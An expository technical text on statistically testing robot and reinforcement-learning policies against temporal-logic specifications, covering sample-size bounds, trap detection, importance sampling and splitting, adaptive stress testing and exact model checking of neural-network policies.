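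A deadline removes the difficulty because an exit too rare to appear in the samples has little effect on the probability of success before the deadline. With 200 steps, the correct action succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^200, which is below 0.05 if q is less than about 0.000256. Either action is then within ε = 0.05 of optimal. For any larger q, about 9,000 samples keep the learner's error probability below 5%, so a single sample size works for every q.

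Yang and colleagues also tested several learning algorithms published between 2014 and 2020. On the pair above, they varied q from 0.1 to 0.001, allowed between 10 and 100,000 samples, and measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. For each q, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as samples increased, but the number needed for 90% success grew steeply as q fell. An operator who doesn't know q can't tell how many samples are enough. The theorem also applies to newer algorithms, though they may learn faster.

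### What the tester needs to know in advance

The theorem is about a single algorithm that must work in every environment. A tester who knows something about the particular environment can do better. Kueffner and colleagues call the environment a white box if the tester knows all the transition probabilities, and a grey box if the tester knows only which transitions are possible. In a black box, the tester knows neither, but may know p_min, a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. Kueffner and colleagues note that a tester with neither p_min nor the list of possible transitions can give no general guarantee about reaching a goal with no time limit.

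In a grey box, the tester can use the transition graph to find the states from which the goal is unreachable. The tester stops a run when the robot reaches the goal or one of these states. If the number of states is finite, the run stops with probability 1. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) points out that this may not hold for an infinite chain. On an endless plain, for example, wind could keep carrying a robot further from the goal. The goal would always remain reachable in principle, so the tester would never stop the run.

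In a black box, p_min limits how well an exit can hide. If a state has a transition to a hazard, the robot takes it with probability at least p_min on each visit. The zero-failure test with θ = 1 − p_min therefore gives the number of visits needed to rule out such a transition:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min).

If p_min is 0.01, the tester needs to observe 299 safe steps of the two-state patrol robot to conclude, at the 5% error level, that the transition to the hazard doesn't exist. Without that transition, the robot stays safe forever with probability 1.

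That conclusion depends on the assumed value of p_min. If the true value of q is 0.0001 and the tester wrongly assumes that p_min is 0.01, the robot has a 97% chance of completing 299 safe steps, but it will eventually touch a hazard with probability 1. The developer of a simulator can often read p_min from its code. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2017) gives chemical reactions as another case where such bounds are typically known. On a real floor, however, it is hard to rule out an event with a probability of one in a million.

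### Detecting sets of states that a run cannot leave

Once the policy is fixed, every run in a finite environment eventually enters a set of states that it can't leave, called a bottom strongly connected component, and visits each of those states infinitely often. If the component contains the robot's charger, the run satisfies GF charger. The tester therefore needs to identify the component, and can then ignore the rest of the run because it can't change the result.

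The method of Daca and colleagues does this while the run is in progress. It records every transition so far and looks for a group of states that the run has entered and not left. Suppose the robot has been going back and forth between two cells. If an exit exists, it leads out of at least one of them, and the robot has not taken it on any visit to that cell. With p_min = 0.01, 459 visits to each cell reduce the probability of missing an exit this way to 1%.

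A run can pass through several groups that look like traps before it reaches a real one, and each is another chance of error. The method therefore gives the i-th suspected trap an error level of δ/2^i and counts only visits made after the group first looked like a trap. For δ = 0.01 and p_min = 0.01, the first suspected trap needs 528 visits to each of its states, and each later one needs about 69 more. These numbers don't depend on the size of the rest of the environment. An earlier method calculated the length of the runs in advance, and that length grew like (1/p_min)^|S|, where |S| is the number of states. With ten states and p_min = 0.01, that is 10^20.

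Each run's verdict now has a small probability of being wrong, so the tester has to allow for this in the threshold. Suppose the policy must satisfy GF charger with probability at least 0.95, and the error level for each run is 0.001. A policy below the threshold can then appear to succeed on a run with probability at most 0.951, so the zero-failure test needs 60 clean runs instead of 59. The runs are long, because the robot must visit every state of the first suspected trap 757 times. If the requirement is to reach a goal, the only possible mistake is giving up on a run too early, which lowers the score, so the usual 59 runs are enough.

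Daca and colleagues compared their method with PRISM's exact calculation and other sampling methods. On a grid world with 750 million states, their method finished in 5.8 seconds, while PRISM ran out of memory. But it exceeded its 15-minute limit on a constructed chain of only 39 states, where runs pass through many false traps. PRISM took two seconds on that chain. Large traps also slow the method down, because the run has to visit every state in them many times. When the largest trap in another constructed model grew from 50 to 500 states, the time rose from 12 to 431 seconds.

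### Searching over policies without a deadline

When the policy isn't fixed, the corresponding structure is an end component, which consists of a set of states and some of their actions. Using only those actions, the robot can stay in the set forever and move from any state in it to any other. It may be able to leave by choosing a different action.

End components can keep the upper bound too high in programs that calculate upper and lower bounds on the best attainable probability. Suppose two cells each have an action that leads to the other, and the program starts by giving every undecided state an upper bound of 1. Each cell's upper bound then stays at 1 because the other's does, even if the goal is out of reach. The program has to detect the component and reduce both cells' upper bounds to the value of the best way out, or to 0 if there is none.

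Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, decide when this is safe by sampling every action that seems to stay inside the component. They use the same formula for n, with an error level for each transition. Six samples are enough in their small example, where p_min = 1/3 and the error level is 0.1. For a robot with 100 cells, four actions per cell and p_min = 0.01, splitting a total error of 5% among all possible transitions leaves 0.000125% for each. Each action then needs about 1,350 samples, which the program can combine from all its runs.

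It also needs little data to update its bounds. Suppose an action has led to the goal once and to a dead end four times. At an error level of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.48, so the probability of reaching the dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound on success falls from 1 to 0.68. An earlier algorithm would need more than a billion steps before its first update on the same example.

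For five of the 16 test problems, the table shows how wide the resulting interval for the best attainable probability was after at most 30 minutes.

| Problem | States | Grey box | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.87 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 0 | 1 |

In the grey-box setting, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on all 16 problems. In the black-box setting, it was that narrow on only six, and on five it still ran from 0 to 1, which is correct but uninformative. The black-box program has to allow for next states it has never seen, so its lower bound counts all the unaccounted-for probability as failure and its upper bound counts it all as success. These widths may be slightly too small for the stated confidence because of the bug that Kueffner and colleagues later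 found in the published code.

If p_min is unknown, a program can guess it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns in stages. In stage k, it assumes that p_min is 1/2^k and sets both the error level and the allowed distance from the best policy to the same value. If the true p_min is 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards. The error levels add up to a finite total, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages go wrong. The allowed distance also eventually falls below the gap between the best policies and all others, so from some stage on the program returns only optimal policies. The operator can't tell when that stage has arrived, so the result supports continued learning but gives no basis for approving the current policy.

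### Knowing how long the runs must be

A tester could also know how long a run takes to show its long-term behaviour. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) call this the ε-recurrence time T. For a fixed policy, T is the smallest number of steps in which a run visits every state of some trap at least twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest such number over all policies that choose actions based only on the current state.

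Given T, a tester can evaluate a fixed policy by running it repeatedly for T steps and judging each run by the trap that its recorded transitions suggest. Stopping the runs at T changes the share of successes by at most ε. If the tester does as many runs as Okamoto's bound requires for precision ε, the total error is at most 2ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

To find a good policy in an unknown MDP, their algorithm, ω-PAC, repeats three steps:

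1. It treats a state-action pair as known once it has k samples, and assumes that every unknown pair leads to certain success.
2. It calculates the best policy for this optimistic model and runs it for T steps.
3. It updates the model, and stops when the policy can reach only known pairs within T steps.

The optimistic assumption sends the robot towards pairs it hasn't yet tried often enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the best. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of steps spent on policies more than 9ε below the best is at most of order

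|S|³ · |A| · T³ / ε⁴,

where |A| is the number of actions. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because T appears in the bound. In their pair of MDPs, T grows without limit as q approaches 0.

Perez and colleagues tried the algorithm on a small grid where the robot had to keep visiting two places and avoid a trap. The problem had 12 combined states of robot and automaton, four actions and a recurrence time of 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula for k gives about 71 million samples per state-action pair, and the guarantee is only that the policy is within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes. Every run they observed produced an optimal policy, which suggests far fewer samples would have been enough.

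The operator still has to know T. Perez and colleagues derive an upper limit from p_min and the number of states:

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the grid, where the smallest transition probability is 0.2, this limit is about 20 billion steps, compared with the true value of 19. It allows for the robot having to make the least likely move 12 times in a row. An operator who knows only p_min would do better to look for traps during the runs.

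Fu and Topcu's earlier paper, *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014), gives a PAC algorithm that takes a finite horizon T as input. The algorithm aims for a policy whose probability of success within T steps is close to the best probability of ever succeeding, so T must be long enough for the two probabilities to be comparable. It also needs enough samples of every state, including those that a good policy would never visit. The number of samples grows with T, and *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) observes that this makes the algorithm unsuitable for formulas without a time limit.

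### Changing the question

Most operators will instead replace the unlimited requirement with one they can check with finite runs, most simply by adding a deadline. The test may then underestimate how often the policy satisfies ¬hazard U goal, because some unfinished runs would still reach the goal. It may overestimate how often the policy satisfies G ¬hazard, because some runs that are safe at the deadline will fail later.

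Suppose the tester stops 500 runs of the delivery robot at 200 steps. The robot has reached the goal in 470 runs and touched a hazard in 10, and the other 20 are undecided. If all these runs could continue, the final share of successes would be between 470/500 = 0.94 and 490/500 = 0.98. Discarding the undecided runs would give 470/480 = 0.979, which is close to the most favourable case. Continuing the 20 runs is better, since it narrows the range without assuming how they would end.

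No fixed time limit is long enough for every environment. *Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems* (2023) proves this for a testing strategy that restarts runs when they seem to be failing. If the strategy always restarts within a fixed number of steps, it fails when a robot must cross a corridor slightly longer than that limit, because every run is restarted before the robot reaches the end. If the waiting time grows without limit after repeated restarts, the strategy eventually finds a successful run with probability 1, provided one is possible, but no one can say in advance how long this will take.

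A tester can also end each run at random and weight the successes to correct for the early stops. If every step ends the run with probability 0.01, a run survives 200 steps with probability 0.134, so a success at step 200 counts as about 7.5 successes. The estimate is correct on average, but late successes are rare and have very large weights. According to Daca and colleagues, a guarantee for this method requires knowing a property of the chain that is as hard to calculate as the answer.

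Discounting reduces the reward for late success. A robot that reaches the goal at step t receives γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The average reward equals the probability of reaching the goal before a random breakdown that occurs with probability 1 − γ at each step. Suppose a safe route always reaches the goal in 100 steps, and a risky one reaches it in 10 steps half the time and otherwise ends in a hazard. With γ = 0.99, the average reward is 0.366 for the safe route and 0.452 for the risky one, so the learner chooses the risky route. With γ = 0.999, the averages are 0.905 and 0.495, so it chooses the safe route.

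A discount factor close enough to 1 gives the right order in this example, but how close it must be depends on the unknown environment. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof that no general translation of a goal-reaching objective into discounted reward guarantees that a policy near-optimal for the reward is also near-optimal for reaching the goal. Discounting may still be useful in training, provided the operator tests the resulting policy against the original formula.

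The remaining choice is to keep the test and limit the claim to the duration it covered. Suppose the patrol robot completes 59 runs of 200 steps without touching a hazard. The tester can claim with 95% confidence that the robot stays safe for 200 steps with probability at least 0.95. If the operator wants it to work for 20,000 steps, this is very weak evidence that it will stay safe throughout. Even if the risk is the same at every step, a robot that survives each 200-step period with probability 0.95 survives 100 such periods with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%. At 0.99 per period, the probability is only 37%.

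To survive 20,000 steps with probability 0.95, the robot must survive each 200-step period with probability about 0.9995. Showing this takes 5,841 clean runs of 200 steps, or about 1.17 million steps. The direct test takes 59 clean runs of 20,000 steps, or 1.18 million steps. Short runs therefore save almost no steps, and they are valid only if the risk stays constant.

That assumption can easily fail. Suppose the robot's estimate of its own position drifts a little with every step and, after about 3,000 steps, is so far off that the robot steers into a hazard. Each new run resets the estimate, so the robot would pass any number of 200-step tests and fail every 20,000-step patrol. To find this fault, the tester needs longer runs, or a simulator that can start the robot with the position error it would have late in a patrol.

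## How can violations too rare for ordinary runs be measured?

A robot that works close to people may have to meet a far stricter requirement than 0.95. Suppose the operator wants it to touch a hazard in at most one run in a million. By the zero-failure test, showing this with 95% confidence takes

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 million

clean runs. At one minute per run, a single robot would need almost six years.

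*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) gives failure probabilities for highly reliable systems from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻²⁰ or lower. It notes that exact model checking gets no harder as an event gets rarer, but a crowded floor usually has too many states to check this way.

### Why precision has to be relative

Let v = 1 − p be the probability that a run violates the specification. By Okamoto's bound, 18,445 runs are enough to estimate v to within 0.01. If v is one in a million, there is about a 98% chance that none of these runs violates the specification, in which case the tester reports 0 ± 0.01. That report is correct, but it would also be correct for a policy that fails once in 200 runs.

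For rare violations, the useful measure is the error as a share of the true value:

relative error = (v̂ − v) / v.

With n ordinary runs, the relative error in estimating the violation probability v has a standard deviation of about 1/√(nv), where nv is the expected number of violations. Reducing this standard deviation to 10% therefore takes about 100 violations, or 100 million runs if v is one in a million. Budde and colleagues list two sequential algorithms, AdaSelect and EBStop, that guarantee a chosen relative error, but a tester using them on ordinary runs still has to wait for violations to occur.

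### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester changes the simulator's probabilities so that violations become common, then weights each run to undo the change. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write the weight of a run as a product over its steps. If d(x | s) is the true probability of a chance event x in state s, and g(x | s) is the changed probability, then

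W = Π d(x_t | s_t) / g(x_t | s_t), and v̂ = (1/n) · (sum of W over the runs that violate).

Each violating run is weighted by its true probability divided by its probability in the changed environment, so its expected contribution to the estimate is its true probability. The policy's action probabilities appear in both and cancel, so the tester can treat the network as a black box but must know the environment's probabilities.

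Suppose the robot hits a hazard only if it slips at each of three places in a corridor, and each slip has probability 0.01, so the violation probability v is 10⁻⁶. The tester raises each slip probability to 0.5. One run in eight now ends in a hazard, and each of these runs has weight (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶. If 125 of 1,000 runs violate, the estimate is 0.125 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶. Its relative standard error is 8.4%, which ordinary testing would reach only after about 143 million runs.

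The ideal change would produce only violating runs, in their true proportions. Here, setting the slip probability to 1 at all three places does this, giving every run a weight of exactly 10⁻⁶ and leaving no sampling error. In general, the tester would need to know the violation probability already to construct the ideal change. The cross-entropy method approaches it by repeatedly simulating with the current probabilities and refitting them to the weighted runs that violated. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards, 2012) applies the method to a small set of parameters, which avoids storing a changed probability for every transition.

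Changing the probabilities at too many steps makes the weights vary widely. If the tester raises the slip probability from 0.01 to 0.05 at all 200 steps, the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is about 750. A few runs in a thousand then account for most of the total weight.

### How a poor change hides violations

Suppose the robot then crosses a second corridor with three similar places, which the tester has overlooked. The true v is now 2 × 10⁻⁶. Because the tester raises the slip probabilities only in the first corridor, the chance of seeing any violation in the second during 1,000 runs is less than 0.1%. The tester will almost always report about 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 8%, and cannot tell from the data that this estimate omits half the risk.

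The estimator is still unbiased because rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. Very occasionally, a run violates the specification in the neglected corridor, and its weight can push the estimate to thousands of times the true value. If the tester had set the slip probabilities in the first corridor to 1, no run would reach the other corridor, and even the long-run average would be wrong. To avoid this bias, the changed simulator must be able to produce every violating run that the real environment can.

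Delecki and colleagues observed this kind of error in a simulated pendulum that could fall to the left or the right, with a failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They gave each method 50,000 samples and repeated the experiment ten times. The cross-entropy method, which used one distribution of disturbances for all states, learned to push the pendulum only one way. Its relative error was −0.54 ± 0.05, so it consistently underestimated the failure probability by about half. Ordinary sampling had a relative error of −0.39 ± 0.99, a spread wide enough to show that its estimates were unreliable.

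Their own method trains a neural network to choose the distribution of disturbances according to the current state. It found both kinds of fall, and its relative error was −0.04 ± 0.06. The reference value came from ten million ordinary runs with about 200 failures, so it has its own standard error of about 7%. The controllers in these experiments were mostly rule-based, so the results show how well the method estimates rare failures, but not how often learned policies fail.

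Testers often draw a share λ of the runs from the unchanged simulator as a precaution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests language models, uses such a defensive mixture to bound the weights. If the tester calculates each weight from the whole mixture, no weight can exceed 1/λ. This limits how far a single run can distort the estimate, but violations in the neglected corridor remain about as rare as in ordinary runs.

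### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the environment's probabilities alone. The tester defines a series of levels, each closer to a violation than the last, and saves the state of every run that reaches the next level. New runs then start from the saved states. If φ₁, …, φ_M are the levels and φ_M is the violation itself, then

v = P(φ₁) · P(φ₂ | φ₁) · … · P(φ_M | φ_{M−1}).

If there are six levels and a run has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each from the one before, the violation probability v is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. The tester starts 1,000 runs at each stage, and about 100 of them reach the next level. If all saved states at a level are equally likely to lead to a violation, these 6,000 partial runs give a relative standard error of about 23%. Ordinary testing would need about 18 million full runs for the same error.

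*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes two versions of importance splitting. Fixed Effort works in stages, as in this example. RESTART splits a run into copies when it rises a level and merges them when they fall back.

Splitting requires a simulator that can save and restore its full state, including any memory in the policy, but the tester doesn't need to know the environment's probabilities. The restarted runs must also encounter new random events. If only the starting position is random, every copy repeats the original run.

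The levels can come from the specification. When a violation requires several events in order, each completed event can be a level. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) scores the combined state of the model and the automaton that tracks the formula, but says that users usually have to write the score function by hand.

Signal temporal logic already defines a margin that can serve as the score. As *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) explains, the margin of a condition such as "distance to the hazard ≥ 0" is the distance itself. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" joins all the steps with "and", so the margin for avoiding hazards is the robot's smallest distance to a hazard so far. The tester can set levels at 100, 60, 35, 20, 10 and 0 centimetres.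 The smallest distance so far never increases during a run, so a run that has reached one level can't return to an earlier one.

*Model Checking as Control* (2015) notes that the variance is smallest when the conditional probabilities are about equal. The tester can use pilot runs to choose distances that achieve this.

A score based on distance alone doesn't help with missed deadlines, because a robot can be close to its goal and still arrive late if people keep blocking its way. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) finds that levels defined without timers are ineffective when the rare event depends on unlikely timing. For the 200-step deadline, the score should compare the remaining distance with the remaining time.

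Splitting can also produce an underestimate. Suppose 99% of the runs that come within a metre of a hazard reach that point beside a shelf, where the robot always recovers, and 1% reach it beside a staircase, where the robot sometimes falls. If the tester saves 100 of these states, there is a 37% chance that none is beside the staircase. In that case, all later runs start beside the shelf, and the tester reports no violations.

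### Searching for a violation

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A developer who wants to repair a policy may need only an example of how it fails.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely run that ends in a violation. The policy under test stays fixed, and a reinforcement learning program chooses the chance events, such as when the robot slips and where people walk. The program's reward can be the logarithm of each event's probability, plus a bonus for a violation. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in a violation, the most likely one has the highest total reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the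 method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that a program rewarded for choosing likely events may learn to choose only those and never find a failure. Developers often add a hint, such as a reward for bringing a pedestrian closer to the car. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used an exploration algorithm, Go-Explore, that found failures without such hints. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the original form of adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable crashes and to repeat the same kinds of failure. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the search.

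A single violation that can occur in the real environment proves that p is below 1, but doesn't show whether v is above one in a million. The probability of the most likely violating run doesn't settle this either, because v is the sum of the probabilities of all violating runs, and there may be very many. The share of searches that succeed depends on how good the search program is, so it doesn't measure v. A search that finds nothing puts no bound on v, because it may have missed violating runs.

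In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared the effort needed to find a failure with the effort needed to estimate the probability of failure. They tested learned policies for a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. This gave too few falls to train a network to predict them, so they trained the network on records of earlier, weaker versions of the policy. They searched for failures by drawing many starting conditions and running the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and they estimated the probability of failure by using the same predictions for importance sampling.

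| Task | Car, ordinary runs | Car, guided runs | Humanoid, ordinary runs | Humanoid, guided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median policy) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate v within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guided estimation took far more episodes than guided search because it has to cover every important kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues warn that if the network underestimates the risk of failure from some starting conditions, an estimate from a limited sample will often be too low. They could check their estimates for the humanoid against 20 million ordinary episodes, but this check would be infeasible for a policy that fails once in a billion episodes. Their approach also assumes that the final policy's failures are related to those of its predecessors.

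### A recent test on walking and grasping robots

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling to evaluate policies for a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2. A small network scored the risk of 10,000 possible bumps and dips in the terrain, and the simulator chose the riskier ones more often. After further training on difficult terrain, the estimated failure rate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000 runs. Each estimate used about 120,000 weighted runs. At least 681 of the original policy's runs failed, while ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures on average.

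The same network guided both training and evaluation. If it underestimated the risk of failure on some kind of terrain, both would rarely include that terrain. The estimated failure rate could then fall by more than the true rate.

He and colleagues also tested a physical arm that placed a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated a failure rate of 11.15% before the extra training (95% interval 6.22–16.72%) and 3.72% after it (1.31–6.63%). The second interval is about as narrow as 200 ordinary trials would give. The researchers describe the estimates as imprecise and report an effective sample size of 12.44, a measure of how unevenly the weights are spread. This measure is a poor guide to the precision of the failure rate because it includes the weights of successful trials, which don't enter the estimate. In the corridor example, the 1,000 runs have an effective sample size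 of only about 133, although their estimate is as precise as one from 143 million ordinary runs.

### Which estimates come with a guarantee?

The intervals for the arm come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the 50 recorded trials. Their coverage is only asymptotically valid, and they can't account for kinds of failure absent from those trials. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* also describes the usual simulation intervals as asymptotic. Some importance-sampling programs divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that the resulting estimate equals the true value only in the limit.

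Importance sampling keeps a sound finite-sample guarantee if the tester can prove an upper limit on the weights of violating runs. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, with that limit as the range. In the single-corridor example, every violating run has the same weight, so the tester can compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the 125 violations in 1,000 runs and multiply its endpoints by 8 × 10⁻⁶, which gives 0.84 to 1.18 violations per million runs. The guarantee depends on knowing that the robot can't hit a hazard without those three slips, which is hard to prove when the policy is a neural network.

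*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a mixture to limit the weights and derives a finite-sample bound on the failure probability. The mixture's limit of 1/λ is weak because it requires no knowledge of where failures occur. With λ = 0.1, an unsuspected kind of violation with a true probability of one in a million may occur in only one run in ten million. Ruling it out would then take about 30 million runs, ten times as many as ordinary testing needs.

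Lower bounds on v are easier to guarantee than upper bounds. The importance-sampling estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ therefore gives a lower bound of 5 × 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence. Budde and colleagues find similarly that, for average rewards with no known maximum, sampling alone can give sound lower bounds but not upper ones. An operator who wants to approve a robot needs an upper bound. Without proof of where violations can arise, a sound upper bound of one in a million still takes about three million ordinary runs.

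## What have tests of neural-network policies found, and do the results carry over to deployment?

Most published tests of neural-network policies look for failures common enough to appear in ordinary runs. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) combines a trained network with an MDP of its environment. At each step, the simulator gives the network the current state and carries out the action the network returns. The tester can sample runs of the resulting Markov chain without examining the network's weights. If the network picks an action the current state doesn't allow, the run stalls and can't reach the goal.

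Checking a network's decisions one at a time doesn't show how often its runs will succeed. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes a network that learns to cross a frozen lake by copying an expert. Suppose it copies the expert in every state except one, where it steps towards a hole. Its accuracy is almost perfect, but most runs will fail if most routes pass through that state.

### Maps of success on a racetrack

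The first experiments used Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game in which a vehicle drives across a grid to a finish line. At each step, the driver changes the vehicle's velocity by at most one unit in each direction. In the noisy version, this change fails with probability 0.2 and the vehicle keeps its old velocity. The specification is ¬crashed U goal, the robot's formula without the 200-step limit.

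The tester ran each network from every cell of the track, starting at rest, and coloured the cell by its success rate. The estimates were meant to be within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence, and no run lasted longer than 10,000 steps. Okamoto's bound would require 18,445 runs per cell at these settings, but the program needed fewer for very bad and very good policies.

This confidence level applies to each cell separately. If the tester ran the policy from every cell on a map of 30 × 33 cells, about 50 of the 990 estimates could be off by more than 0.01. Getting all 990 within 0.01 with the same confidence would take 52,933 runs per cell, by Okamoto's bound with a Bonferroni correction. The extra runs would be needed to certify every cell, but not to find the weaknesses in these maps, which were far larger than 0.01.

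On the smallest track, crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1. On the other two tracks, they exceeded 0.5 over large areas, although the tester had chosen the networks with the highest returns (the total discounted reward that training tries to maximise). On one track, another 20,000 training episodes slightly raised the average return and the overall success rate, but the success rate near the start fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a network whose training episodes all began at the starting line first reached the goal by the lower route and never learned to drive the upper part. Neither weakness was visible in the training curves.

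The reward plotted in these curves also differs from the specification. The developers gave 100 points for reaching the goal and subtracted 20 to 50 for a crash. With a larger penalty, the vehicle learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with a smaller one it tended to crash early. The developers chose values that made training work, so the return doesn't translate into a satisfaction probability.

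Later experiments divided the track into finer cells, and the largest model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell hardly changed, as the formulas for testing one policy predict, but each run took longer.

The toolbox MoGym extended this kind of test to other formal models and linked it to standard training software. On Racetrack, the average return levelled off, but tests after every 1,000 training episodes found that some of the later networks were nearly optimal while others reached the goal only about 20% of the time. The best network had an estimated success rate of 97.30%, compared with 99.99% for an optimal policy. On a second problem, the best network's estimated rate was 86.57%, above the true optimum of 86.45%. The difference is within the allowed error of one percentage point, and choosing the highest of many estimates makes an overestimate more likely.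 Training failed on two other problems, so there was no useful policy to test.

### Testing without a formal model

Mazouni and colleagues point out that deep statistical model checking needs an executable formal model. Most reinforcement learning environments are ordinary simulation programs. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues therefore built *PyDSMC*, a tool that works with any environment that uses Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface. The tester writes a function that examines a finished run and returns 1 or 0, so the tool can check bounded temporal formulas as well as rewards.

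In one example from Gros and colleagues, a robot must cross a small grid with moving obstacles within 144 steps. It reached the goal in 49% of runs, and its estimated collision probability was 0. Because the average run lasted 112 steps, they conclude that the robot often stood still until time ran out. An operator who tested only the safety property G≤144 ¬hazard would have approved the robot even though it failed to reach the goal in about half of its runs.

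By default, the tool uses the same unsound intervals as most other tools. It accepted the collision estimate as precise enough after the first 1,000 runs, with an interval from 0 to 0. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 1,000 runs without a collision extends to 0.37%. Users can request sound methods such as Clopper-Pearson, which needed about twice as many runs in the experiments. Most of the extra runs probably come from planning for the worst case of p = 0.5.

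### Calculating the probability exactly

If the environment is small enough, the tester doesn't need to sample. *COOL-MC* (2022) connects trained policies to Storm, a program that calculates the exact probability that a temporal formula holds. COOL-MC builds a Markov chain by following the policy's most probable action in each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the method to policies that draw their actions at random.

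Their program starts at the initial state and queries the network for its action probabilities. It adds every state reachable by an action with non-zero probability, then repeats this from the new states until it finds no more. Multiplying the network's probabilities by those of the environment gives the chain, which Storm then solves. The network can have any number of layers because the program only uses its outputs. But the environment must have a complete MDP model with discrete states and actions, and the policy can't have memory.

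The table compares two versions of the same trained networks.

| Probability calculated | Most probable action only | Actions drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Cross a road safely (Freeway) | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Collide before step 100 (Avoidance) | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
| Ever collide (Crazy Climber) | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

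In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall. The version of the policy that always takes the most probable action never collides, while the random version eventually collides with probability 1.0. A test of one version can therefore give no information about the other. The random version may still collide rarely, because the formula has no time limit and even a tiny recurring risk makes an eventual collision certain.

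Building the chain and querying the network took nearly all of the 1,313 seconds. Storm needed only 0.4 seconds for the whole Crazy Climber environment without a policy. At the speed of the 1,313-second run, checking a policy that could reach all 150 million states of the largest Racetrack model would take about 56 days.

An exact calculation has no error level, so an operator can check fifty policies with p = 0.94 without any passing by luck. It also handles very rare violations and formulas without a deadline. When the robot is alone on a floor of 100 cells and its policy counts its 200 steps, the chain has about 20,000 states, and exact checking is the better choice. With ten people on the floor, there are too many states to check exactly. Systems with continuous positions and speeds are also difficult. In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang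 and Pajic use statistical model checking for physical systems under neural control because exhaustive search doesn't scale to them.

Exact checking removes sampling error but not error in the model. If the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, the calculated satisfaction probability is exact only for the modelled floor.

### When each run needs a real robot

Tests on physical robots often use as few as 50 trials per policy, as He and colleagues did with their banana-placing arm. With so few trials, developers often ask whether a new policy is better than the old one, which can take fewer trials than measuring either policy's performance precisely.

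To compare two policies, the tester can run both from the same starting positions and keep only the pairs of runs in which one succeeds and the other fails. If the new policy is no better, it wins at most half of these pairs on average. The tester can place hypothetical bets on the new policy at even odds in each pair and declare it better when the capital reaches 20 times its starting value, again with at most a 5% risk of error.

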